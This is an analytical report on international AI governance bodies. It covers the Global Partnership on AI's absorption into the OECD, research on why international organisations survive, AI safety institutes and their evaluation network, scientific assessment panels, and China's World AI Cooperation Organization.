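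Much of this work, including the policy tracking and the Hiroshima scheme, was previously based at the OECD. In December 2026, after its first analysis of the latest company reports, the OECD published *Governing agentic AI*, a post on how the companies control AI agents. The website it appeared on now carries the logos of both the OECD and the partnership, and still has a page for each of the old partnership's four working groups alongside the OECD's own subjects.

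The OECD's September 2026 paper on AI agents is an example of the new arrangement. OECD staff interviewed organisations in several regions and industries about how they build, use and control agents. The paper came out while governments were still deciding what to do about agents, and it contains the sort of practical evidence the old partnership collected in its workplace interviews. But the OECD is the named author, the paper belongs to the OECD's own series, and the partnership appears among its keywords. The listing doesn't show whether the partnership's experts proposed the study or OECD staff would have done it anyway.

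Farming is more likely to have come from the partnership's side. It was a theme of the centres' project workshop in Paris in May 2024, before the merger, and later appeared in the Belgrade declaration and among the priorities in New Delhi. The Slovak plan for Bratislava also set aside time for a partnership project on checking the safety of generative AI. This evidence is limited, but it suggests that experts' subjects can still reach ministers.

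### The centres since the merger

The three support centres, in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, lost their formal control of the partnership's projects and responded by working together. After the Paris workshop, CEIMIA, Inria and Japan's NICT signed a memorandum, and they now run what they call a network operations centre. The network operations centre has no common budget, since each support centre is independent and raises its own money. Their joint projects use the separate brand. They plan to take ideas from a yearly workshop through research, a trial stage and training for users.

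CEIMIA says it has concentrated more on these associated projects since the merger. One of the larger ones pairs start-ups with mentors who help them build AI products responsibly and reach more users. The partnership launched it in 2023, and CEIMIA extended it to West Africa in 2024 with Canada's International Development Research Centre. Forty African mentors took a course on AI governance in Africa, gender equality and how to evaluate AI systems. About 20 of them now lead the work there with the African Centre for Technology Studies. The project has continued since the merger, and local people have taken over part of it, which happened with few of the partnership's earlier projects.

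Attendance at the workshops rose and then fell. The Paris workshop had about 120 participants from 24 countries. Tokyo's, in May 2025, had 140 from 36 countries, 22 of them members, and included experts from both the old partnership and the OECD. In May 2026 the centres met in Brazil at the invitation of its science ministry, with 75 government representatives and experts from over 15 countries, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). One smaller meeting is not enough to show that interest is falling, and Brazil is a long journey for the European and Asian members. Holding the meeting there also gave a country outside the OECD a larger role.

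Funding is a more serious problem for CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, than for its partners. Inria and NICT are national research institutes with other work, so either could continue without the partnership, whereas CEIMIA exists because of it. The Canadian government's 2019 pledge covered five years, so it would have run out in about 2025 if the five years began when the centre opened.

By March 2025 CEIMIA valued the projects it took part in at a total of C$12.1 million. Nearly 60% of this came from Britain and Singapore, for projects that had begun before the merger. The other sources were smaller and included C$475,000 from philanthropists and C$584,000 from partnerships with other research centres.

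For 2025–26, CEIMIA planned to become more resilient by finding other sources of income, in what it called in its report a complex geopolitical situation. In a May 2026 press release, its director, Sophie Fallaha, said the centre would align its future work with Canada's forthcoming national AI strategy and help consolidate the country's leadership in responsible AI. In the same release, CEIMIA is described as a "neutral broker". The two aims can coexist, but other governments, such as Brazil's or Poland's, may wonder whether the centre will put Canada's priorities first.

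CEIMIA's projects already had strong Canadian involvement. It reported that 86% of its projects in the year to March 2025 involved experts or organisations from Quebec or elsewhere in Canada, compared with 78% since 2021. An earlier CEIMIA figure was 56%, so it has probably changed how it counts, and the rise may not be real. Oversight has certainly changed. Under the old rules, other governments approved the working groups' plans through the Executive Council, but for associated projects they now get three weeks to comment.

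### A rescue or an ending

Supporters of the merger can fairly point out that without it, the staff would have had no employer on 1 July 2024 unless members had found a new host within a few months. The OECD provided a permanent host. The partnership also got a steadier budget, more members and a place in policy work that its founders had denied it. India, Brazil, Serbia and others kept an equal say, which they do not have elsewhere in the OECD. Brookings called the change a "mid-course correction" and argued that the old structure had put two countries in charge of all the substantive work. If the main problem was that governments ignored the experts, putting both in the same process is a sensible remedy.

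A less generous view is that governments kept the name and closed the institution. Canada and France had wanted an independent body, and its experts chose their own chair and approved their own reports. They lost both powers when they joined a community of more than 500 people that OECD staff coordinate. Most of the projects that ministers praise resemble the OECD's earlier programme. The independent work continues under different branding at three national centres, which must raise their own funding.

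Both accounts fit the facts so far because they describe different parts of the old partnership. Its intergovernmental side is doing better than it was in 2023. The experts lost their independence within the official programme but kept some of it outside. Whether the network is still useful depends on how much of what the experts propose gets through the new procedure, which is harder for outsiders to see.

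Records of the Plenary would help most, because they could show which projects began with experts, which ones governments changed or refused, and whether countries outside the OECD had ever won an argument there. If several official projects came from the centres' workshops, the merger would look like a rescue, but if nearly all came from OECD staff, the experts would be little more than advisers to the OECD's programme. The partnership has already released a record of its Belgrade Council marked "official use", so it should be able to publish a similar one for the Plenary.

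A second test would be whether a report that at least one member finds unwelcome gets published. The old rules let experts publish such reports, but the experts' vague recommendations suggest they seldom tried. If the Plenary approved one, the need for consensus would be less of an obstacle than it seems. If an associated report on a sensitive subject came out without governments using their three weeks to stop it, that would show that the second route works.

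The answer may be clear sooner from the centres' finances. If governments other than Canada, France and Japan start paying for associated projects, that will show they want the applied work as well as the meetings. If they don't, CEIMIA will probably become a Canadian institute with international partners, and the experts who wanted to build things will have to look for somewhere else to do it.

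## Why some bodies lasted and others did not

An expiring hosting agreement forced the Global Partnership's members to act in 2024, but it does not explain why they had built such a fragile body, or why others from the same years did better or worse. Six explanations recur in histories of the first generation: an unclear mandate, unstable funding, ownership by one or two governments, dependence on American politics, overlap with a stronger organisation, and technology that changed faster than the work plan.

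The table shows whether these conditions held for each of eleven bodies. The entries are judgements based on each body's record. "Partly" means that a condition held for some of the time or some of the work, and "unknown" means that there is too little public information to tell.

| Body | Unclear mandate | Unstable money | One or two owners | Relied on Washington | Stronger rival | Outrun by technology | Fate |
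|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD expert group | No | No | No | No | No | No | Closed, task done |
| OECD Network of Experts | No | No | No | No | No | No | Converted |
| OECD AI Policy Observatory | No | No | No | No | No | No | Continuing |
| Council of Europe committees | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Converted |
| UNESCO expert group | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Closed, task done |
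| AI for health focus group | No | Unknown | No | No | No | Unknown | Converted |
| UN advisory body | No | Unknown | No | No | Partly | No | Closed, task done |
| Global Partnership on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Absorbed |
| AI Partnership for Defense | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably dormant |
| Trade and Technology Council | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Dormant |
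| GlobalPolicy.AI | No | Unknown | No | No | Yes | No | Uncertain |

Ownership is the factor that best matches the outcomes. The three bodies that belonged to one or two governments, counting the EU as one, have all gone dormant or lost their independence. Of the other eight, only GlobalPolicy.AI may have lapsed. The defence partnership is the clearest example. Britain and Canada had both hosted meetings, but neither is known to have called one since the Pentagon stopped. CEIMIA, the Global Partnership's Montreal centre, does not fit this pattern. Canada and Quebec founded it and supplied its core funding, yet it has outlasted the independent partnership it served. Ownership also does not explain when bodies declined, because the Pentagon led the defence partnership in its busiest months too.

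The effect of depending on Washington is hard to separate from the effect of ownership, since American officials ran one of the three bodies and half of another. The Trade and Technology Council fits the view that this dependence mattered, although it was losing momentum before the 2024 election. UNESCO, however, wrote its recommendation and got 193 states to adopt it while the United States was outside the organisation. This is consistent with *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a study of treaty organisations with data to 2014, which found that the risk of death rose with the share of members that left, but that organisations tended to survive the exit of a dominant regional power. Many of those powers later came back, often after reforms. The United States has since rejoined UNESCO and announced another departure. No member formally withdrew from either of the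 dormant bodies. Nobody scheduled their next meetings, and neither had permanent staff to do so.

An unclear mandate did a lot of damage at the Global Partnership, where experts and governments disagreed for years about whether the job included policy. But the transatlantic officials working on AI terms had a clear task and published two editions of their glossary, and their council still lapsed. A clear mandate seems to help a body finish a task, but it does much less to keep governments coming to meetings afterwards.

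Funding likewise explains only part of the difference. The partnership lost staff and time because it relied on voluntary payments, but the Trade and Technology Council stopped even though it relied on officials from two very rich administrations. Some work with uncertain funding has lasted, including UNESCO's country assessments, which depend partly on outside donors.

Of the six factors, overlap does the least to explain which bodies lasted. Six of the eleven did at least some work that a stronger body was also doing, and three of those six finished their work or passed it on. The Council of Europe's committee negotiated its treaty while the EU was writing the AI Act, but unlike the Act, the treaty was open to signature by countries outside Europe. GlobalPolicy.AI had no such advantage over the OECD's observatory, which gave much the same information to the same officials. Overlap probably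 does more harm when two bodies offer the same thing than when they only work on the same subject.

ChatGPT disrupted the Global Partnership's work plan. The OECD was also unprepared for it, but a standing committee of officials there had an existing text to revise and finished the revision within a year. The two dormant bodies declined for reasons that had little to do with technology.

### A parent organisation

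Whether a body belonged to a treaty organisation divides the cases more cleanly than any of the other six conditions. Seven of the eleven bodies belonged to the OECD, the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union or the UN, and all seven finished their task, passed it to a successor or are still working. The other four had no single parent organisation, and they have been absorbed, are dormant or have an uncertain status. A treaty organisation supplies staff and money and is not owned by any single government, so this condition includes much of what the explanations about money and ownership describe.

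There are two reasons not to read too much into this. Most of the seven were temporary committees that were meant to end, so "closed, task done" was an easy result to achieve. Governments may also have sent the work they cared about most to organisations they already trusted, in which case having a parent organisation would be a sign of their commitment as well as a cause of success.

Eleven cases are too few to settle why some bodies lasted and others did not. The Global Partnership meets all six conditions at least in part, so it is impossible to tell from its history which mattered most. The conditions also reinforced one another. Two governments paid for the centres that did the work, which gave other members less of a stake and so less reason to pay. The resulting shortage of common money gave the two founders still more control. American pressure narrowed the mandate, and the narrow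 mandate later kept the partnership out of the work on a code of conduct.

Most of the evidence on motives comes from insiders, and almost nobody has offered any for the defence partnership, so ranking the explanations is a matter of judgement. Ownership and the lack of a parent organisation seem most important, while changes in technology seem to have exposed weaknesses the partnership already had.

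### Wyckoff's argument

Andrew Wyckoff's 2024 Brookings article is the most developed account of what went wrong at the Global Partnership. He attributes its problems to structure, budget and mission, and thinks the mission "most fundamentally plagued" it.

According to Wyckoff, the centres in Montreal and Paris left other members with no real stake in the work and no easy way to fund it, while confusion over the mission frustrated the experts and sent some of them to the OECD. He concludes that the merger would fix all three problems by giving the experts a channel into OECD recommendations, adding stable dues to voluntary contributions, and clarifying the mission.

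He therefore advises the UN, which was then considering new AI bodies, to bring existing networks together instead of channelling work through bodies it controls. He also recommends that it reuse an institution with a track record before building another, and that it not let inclusiveness outweigh speed and capacity, because members can be added later.

The partnership's own documents support much of the diagnosis. The claim about outputs is weaker, because the problem was that too few governments used them.

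Wyckoff also leaves out the failure to renew the hosting memorandum, to which the OECD was a party. Readers of his article could easily think members replaced the old structure only because they had found a better one, when they were also running out of time.

His past as an OECD director is a reason to discount his comparison of the two bodies' usefulness, but not his claims about the structure or the money, which anyone can check.

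The experts' leaders, who were defending their own group, gave a different account. Joanna Shields blamed governments for leaving good tools unused, and her successor as chair, Inma Martinez, wanted a regular channel for governments' questions.

The disagreement is about whether governments would have used the same work if it had come from a better-designed body. The few successes partly support each side. The British electricity data project and Singapore's privacy trials went ahead under the old structure and the old mission, which supports Shields. But each went ahead because one government had taken it on as its own, and Wyckoff complains that the structure gave most members no reason to do that.

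### How often international organisations end

Political scientists have studied survival in much larger samples. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that 218 of 561 international organisations created since 1815, or 39%, had ceased to exist. In her research, organisations with large and varied memberships were more likely to survive. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which combines statistics for 1815 to 2016 with historical case studies, identifies outside shocks as a leading factor in organisations' deaths.

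Debre and Dijkstra studied why the same shocks destroy some organisations but not others. They drew a sample of 150 from a standard list of 534, choosing most at random within each region and policy field and adding a few prominent ones such as the UN. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor, nine had become part of another organisation, and 89 were still working. They used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of an organisation raises or lowers its risk of ending in a given year, if it has lasted until then.

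Secretariat size mattered most to whether an organisation survived. In the main model for the years since 1945, an organisation with more than 50 staff had about 11% of a smaller one's yearly risk of dying. Over the whole period since 1815, the figure was about 23%. Only four large organisations in the sample died. War or the collapse of a political order ended three of them, including the League of Nations.

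The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is the closest precedent for the bodies in the table. It was set up for cooperation on computing, and its members dissolved it after the field changed quickly and UNESCO began to compete with it. Overlap and technology, two of the six explanations, were enough to end a body with a substantial staff.

Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect on survival from rules that make an organisation flexible, such as clauses on withdrawal and amendment. The Global Partnership's members could leave by sending a letter, and they rewrote its terms in 2022, but neither helped when the hosting agreement ran out. Majority voting was associated with a high risk of death in the first decade or so and a lower risk afterwards. The partnership decided by a two-thirds vote when members disagreed, and it lost its independence after four years.

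The effect of staff size on survival may be exaggerated. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had ended. The researchers counted an organisation as small if the literature gave no hint of a sizeable staff, so some defunct organisations may be in the "small" group only because nobody recorded their staff. The researchers also leave open whether staff keep an organisation alive or whether governments give more staff to the organisations they value.

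### Zombies and informal bodies

An organisation can survive and achieve very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all meant to promote trade among their members. She estimated how much each organisation's members should trade, given their wealth, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language, and compared that with their actual trade. She classed an organisation as a zombie if it still operated but its members traded less than expected. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

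Gray attributes the difference to the quality of an organisation's staff and their freedom to act. She used the attractiveness of the headquarters city as one sign of whether an organisation could recruit well. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, found it harder to fill senior posts as conditions declined in Georgetown, Guyana, where its secretariat is based.

The Global Partnership's secretariat was in Paris, which should have helped it keep staff, but turnover was high. This suggests that a good location does not make up for uncertain pay. The secretariat also had little autonomy, because the partnership's rules kept it out of the substance of the experts' work. The partnership met regularly, grew and published, so it was not a zombie by output, but it was nearly one if judged by how much governments used that output, which is closer to Gray's test.

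*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) found that informal bodies tend to last longer than formal ones. It lists 149 groups, such as the G7, in which at least three states meet repeatedly at a high level without a treaty or a secretariat. Only 19 of these, or 13%, had died without a replacement. Another 36 had become more formal by adopting a treaty, adding a secretariat or both. The 94 that remained purely informal were 19 years old on average.

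This is weaker evidence than it looks against blaming the lack of a treaty for the trouble at the AI Partnership for Defense and the Trade and Technology Council, because the study counts a group as dead only after ten years without activity. By that rule, the council would not count as dead until 2034, or the partnership until 2035, even if neither meets again. With a five-year rule, the death rate rises to 18%. Vabulas and Snidal also acknowledge that their list may favour groups that leave a trail, and a forum that stops early leaves less of one.

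Overlap does not seem to endanger organisations in the larger samples either. In *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, a study of the same 534 organisations, the estimated chance of survival rose from 57.5% for those that overlapped least with existing bodies at their founding to 89.7% for those that overlapped most. The effect appeared only where the overlapping organisations shared members, and mainly where the shared members included many of the G7 countries, China and Russia. This is probably because powerful states like having several places to take a question and will keep a spare one going.

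### What the research would have predicted

These studies do not fit the first generation well. Most of the data cover organisations with a treaty and a secretariat of their own. The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe fit that description, but none of the eleven bodies in the table do. The Global Partnership had a secretariat but no treaty, which places it between formal organisations and informal groups. *The new terrain of global governance* has a broader category that would include it, organisations founded on non-binding instruments, which make up about a third of those in operation. The Trade and Technology Council had only two parties, too few for the list of informal groups, and the defence partnership probably does not meet that list's requirement for high-level participants.

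With that caution, the finding on staff fits these cases well. It would have predicted success for committees whose parent organisations had large secretariats, and those are the ones that finished their work or continue. The Global Partnership almost certainly fell below the staffing threshold. Even if all 29 members had paid in full, its common income would have come to about EUR 31,000 for each of 50 employees, before any other cost.

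*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) scored fifteen AI bodies and agreements out of five, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Global Partnership got four, the same as the OECD Principles and the Council of Europe's convention. It had a budget and a secretariat but no assurance of having them the following year, which the score did not measure.

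The research on overlap implies that the Global Partnership should have been safe, because it shared its subject with the OECD and its members with the G7, and nobody did close it. But it became part of another organisation, an outcome the study's argument does not cover. Debre and Dijkstra expected loosely built organisations to be absorbed by stronger ones, but they had only nine such cases, too few to test the idea. The statistics are therefore weakest on absorption, the most likely fate for a body like the Global Partnership.

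*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a policy brief for the United Nations University, distinguishes organisations that lack capacity from those that governments no longer want enough. The Global Partnership largely lacked capacity, at least until 2023. Governments kept joining it, but it had too little money and no quick way to handle a new question, and a stronger host could supply both. The transatlantic council and the defence forum ran short of political demand, which a bigger secretariat could not have created. The brief also warns against treating stagnation as failure, since a body that keeps meeting preserves procedures and contacts that governments may need later. That is a fair defence of the partnership's quiet years, but it is less relevant to the two dormant bodies, which stopped meeting.

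### A 2020 forecast about centralising AI governance

Before the Global Partnership launched, Cihon and colleagues had asked whether the world needed one central organisation for AI or could manage with many. Drawing on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements, they argued that a central body would have more political weight and would spare poorer countries and campaign groups the cost of attending many forums. It would also be slow to create and might be unable to adapt as AI changed. A badly designed central body that governments could not get rid of would be worse than many separate ones. They expected governance to stay fragmented for the time being and recommended watching how that worked out.

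AI governance has stayed fragmented, as some had predicted. Guey and colleagues cite a recent inventory of more than a hundred institutions involved in it. In July 2025 China proposed another, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai. By June 2026 the organization had a purpose but had not specified who would fund it or make its decisions.

The paper's point that negotiations slow down as more parties join has also held up. In its example, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months in the round that began in 1986. In AI, the G7's code of conduct took months and the Council of Europe's treaty took years. UNESCO's recommendation was quicker than the treaty and won far more members, but it isn't binding. That fits another of the paper's arguments, that agreements can usually have many members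 or strict rules, but seldom both.

The warnings about brittleness are harder to judge because nobody built the central body they were about. The Global Partnership came closest, and it did adapt slowly. The paper warned that such a failure would discourage better attempts, or that a weak institution would stand in their way. Neither happened. In 2023 governments went around the partnership, and within a year they had a code, a summit and the first national safety institutes. Having many bodies made that easy, an advantage of fragmentation that the paper had anticipated.

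Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether together they fill gaps before problems become urgent. Conflict has been mild so far. Nothing in AI governance yet resembles the paper's example of a serious conflict, the ozone treaty, which for years encouraged the use of replacement chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The American and European definitions of risk differ, but a company can comply with both at some extra cost.

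A larger conflict may be forming over purposes. Guey and colleagues rated each body's founding text on a scale from rights and safety (negative) to sovereignty and development (positive). China's proposed organisation scored +2, the Global Partnership −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. These scores measure what founders announced, and the bodies may differ more or less in practice.

Coordination has been better than could have been counted on when the paper was written. The EU and the Council of Europe both took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, and the G7 assigned the OECD to collect companies' reports. No central authority told them to do this. But the gains have gone mostly to governments that already belonged to several of these bodies.

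The record on filling gaps is poorer. The paper named highly capable AI as a subject that no international law clearly covered. The Global Partnership's own experts had already raised it, but governments took it up seriously only after ChatGPT had put it in the news.

The paper also described a middle course, in which separate bodies coordinate until they eventually combine, and gave the example of decades of trade agreements coming together in the World Trade Organization. The merger of the Global Partnership with the OECD's AI work is a small example of this. It took only four years, but the members were also about to lose their host.

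## 2024 to 2026: Safety institutes and the design of lasting bodies

The Global Partnership tried to cover all of AI with a borrowed secretariat and unpaid experts. Governments have since divided the work among several bodies. National institutes test AI models and compare methods through a network, two panels of scientists assess the evidence, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to found an AI organisation in Shanghai.

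### The safety institutes and their network

In November 2024, a year after announcing their own AI safety institutes, Britain and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. Kenya was the only founding member that did not belong to the Global Partnership.

The members began by testing models together. At the launch, American, British and Singaporean testers reported on a trial with Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Their main finding was that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 members tested models in ten languages, and then tested AI agents for fraud, data leaks and weak cybersecurity. They presented these exercises as ways to improve testing and did not issue verdicts on the models.

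In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security, leaving out bias and free speech. That June the American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, asked it to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

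The network also changed its name in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suited the American administration, which had just removed "safety" from its own institute's name, though no member gave that as a reason.

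Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a list of agreed practices in February 2026 and their first full guidance that July. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, the outside groups that test models for companies and governments. It covers tests that software can grade without a person reading every answer.

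An evaluator who wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions should first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They then look for a suitable public set of questions. If all the leading models already score near the top, the scores will no longer show which model is better, and if the questions were in a model's training data, its score will be too high. Next, the evaluator tries different prompts and settings, because a badly worded prompt can make a model seem less capable than it is. The grader is often another AI model, so the evaluator should compare its grades with human judgements on a sample of answers.

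The guidance leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, such as a laboratory procedure. These tests bear directly on the dangers governments discussed at Bletchley. Members may cover them later, and the British institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises particular attention to agents next.

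The American institute lost two directors in 2026. One lasted only days in April, and his successor resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST in charge (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST says the center's task is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research (*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

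### Two scientific assessments

The assessment that Britain commissioned from Yoshua Bengio at the Bletchley summit became the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. About 30 governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated advisers who commented on drafts of the first edition, but Bengio and the writers had the final say. Staff at the British institute support the work.

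In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals for three years. The Secretary-General nominated them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel will write a yearly summary that, like the climate panel's reports, is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Governments will discuss the findings at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

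The two assessments overlap but have different audiences. Bengio's report covers a narrower subject, and a small group of governments backs it. The UN panel can also consider development and inequality, and every UN member has a vote on who sits on it.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced it would join China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization before 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The agreement provides for an independent intergovernmental organisation committed to the purposes of the UN Charter (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

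The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil and Serbia also signed. Both belong to the Global Partnership, and Serbia was one of its chairs in 2025, so at least two governments want to belong to both groups.

Xi Jinping, China's president, presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. In a speech the next day, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (quoted in Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

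In a comparison of AI bodies published in June 2026, before the signing, Guey and colleagues gave the proposed organisation one point out of five for institutional machinery. It would probably score higher now that it has a signed agreement and a list of founders. But Xinhua's reports on the agreement do not mention dues or voting rules, which were still unsettled in June.

### Proposals for stronger institutions

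Researchers have proposed more ambitious bodies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) grouped the jobs that might need international cooperation into four possible institutions. Its eleven co-authors included Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They left open whether governments should build new bodies or adapt old ones. The table's last column is a judgement based on what the existing bodies do.

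| Proposed institution | Job | Precedents | Main difficulties | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific view of AI's opportunities and risks | The climate and biodiversity panels | Limited research; political pressure | Bengio's report and the UN panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | The UN's civil aviation and nuclear agencies | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology | None; the institutes' network only writes guidance |
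| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which funds vaccines, and the Global Fund | AI that can also do harm; weak local infrastructure | The Shanghai organisation in its aims, though not yet in its work |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together with computing power and advanced models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting models; drawing researchers away from companies | None; national institutes do some of this work |

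Governments have twice built a scientific commission, the least demanding of the four. It needs no access to company secrets and requires no government to change its laws. The other three need money, powerful models or authority over developers, which governments and companies have been slow to hand over.

Treaties on dangerous technologies offer another model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) is a study of five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the US-Russian nuclear arms agreements, the chemical weapons treaty, the biological weapons treaty, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology.

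The main lesson Wasil and colleagues draw is that agreements need a way to check whether members comply. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites and can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which decides on sanctions. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only through defectors. Wasil and colleagues also found that members use benefits, such as help with civilian nuclear power, to persuade others to join.

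These lessons would be most useful for a treaty that limited what AI developers may do, and no such treaty exists. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium and compare the result with a limit, but governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI models. The network's work on measurement could therefore be a useful early step towards stronger rules, though its members have not promised any.

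### A narrow task or a broad one

The earlier committees that had one text to write generally finished it, while the Global Partnership's experts argued for years about what they were supposed to do. The institutes' network now has a narrow task that its members can complete in stages. It published a guide about seven months after the San Diego meeting. The Shanghai organisation, by contrast, has taken on development, safety, fairness and global governance at once.

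A narrow task also makes it easier to find an audience. In a paper for the network, France's institute advised testers with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. Few of the Global Partnership's projects would have met that standard.

The danger is that members will choose the subjects that are easiest to agree on. The network's own guide warns that automated grading encourages individual evaluators to measure what a machine can score, even when something else matters more. Governments may likewise agree on how to grade multiple-choice questions and put off deciding what to do about a model that deceives its testers.

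A mandate can also be too narrow for a sudden change, as the Global Partnership's was in 2023. The network's published work is about methods, so it could face the same problem if governments needed a joint response to a serious incident. Its members would then have to widen its mandate quickly or turn to another forum.

### A new body or a host

Wyckoff's advice to reuse an organisation with a good record fits the first-generation committees, which, unlike the Global Partnership, never had to look for a host.

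Each institute in the network belongs to its own government, so losing one host would not end the network. But Bengio's report depends on Britain alone as its host, and a British government that lost interest could withdraw the staff. Bengio and other governments might then find another host between editions.

A host institution does not guarantee that staff will have what they need. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a stronger American centre, describes the existing centre's funding as "precarious" and cites reports that the offices of the centre's host, NIST, are "crumbling".

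Reusing an organisation also means accepting its members. The OECD could absorb the Global Partnership because nearly all the partnership's members already worked with the OECD, but it would be an unlikely home for a body that includes China and Russia. Guey and colleagues place China's organisation in the tradition of competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones.

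The UN already includes every country, so universal membership alone does not justify the new organisation China has proposed. Guey and colleagues compared 15 bodies and texts and found that only this proposal and China's 2023 initiative combined membership open to any state with an agenda centred on sovereignty and development. Existing bodies could adopt that agenda, but their current members might block it.

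### What a testing body costs

Wyckoff's figure of US$5 million to US$7 million a year for a new international body comes to US$25 million to US$35 million over five years. The budgets of the American and British institutes show what that money would buy.

The US Congress appropriated up to US$10 million for the American institute for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put this at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of around US$80 million. The Federation of American Scientists put it at about a tenth, which would make the British budget larger.

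| Budget | US$ a year | Compared with Wyckoff's range |
|---|---|---|
| Wyckoff's estimate for a new body | 5–7 million | – |
| American institute, 2026 | Up to 10 million | 1.4 to 2 times |
| American institute under a House bill, 2027–2032 | 20 million | 3 to 4 times |
| British institute | About 80 million | 11 to 16 times |
| Amendment that the House bill's sponsor withdrew | 100 million | 14 to 20 times |

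Wyckoff's estimate of US$7 million a year would run the British institute for about a month. He was writing about bodies like the Global Partnership, which organised experts and produced reports. That sum would be a reasonable budget for a secretariat that helped national institutes compare their methods, but it would not pay for the engineers, computing power and security needed to test the most capable models.

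The American case shows the risk of using the lowest budget as a guide. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, called even US$20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He withdrew his amendment for US$100 million, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 and postponed the decision on funding.

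Each government's share of the cost would still be large. If the network's ten members split a US$80 million budget equally, each would owe US$8 million, nearly as much as the United States spends on its own institute. If 29 countries split the same budget, each would owe about US$2.8 million, more than forty times what Global Partnership members were paying in 2024. Few governments would pay that much for a laboratory in another country when they could spend the money at home.

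### Assessed dues or voluntary money

Members of a treaty organisation usually pay assessed dues, with each owing a share set by agreed rules. The OECD and UNESCO had this income for their AI work, but the Global Partnership did not.

The network's members have not announced a common budget. Each pays for its own institute and its contributions to joint work. This spares them from negotiating dues, but it gives more influence to those with more staff. Britain coordinates the network and has by far the largest known budget, so its methods are likely to spread. Smaller institutes can still have influence. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper in 2026 on one of the network's open questions.

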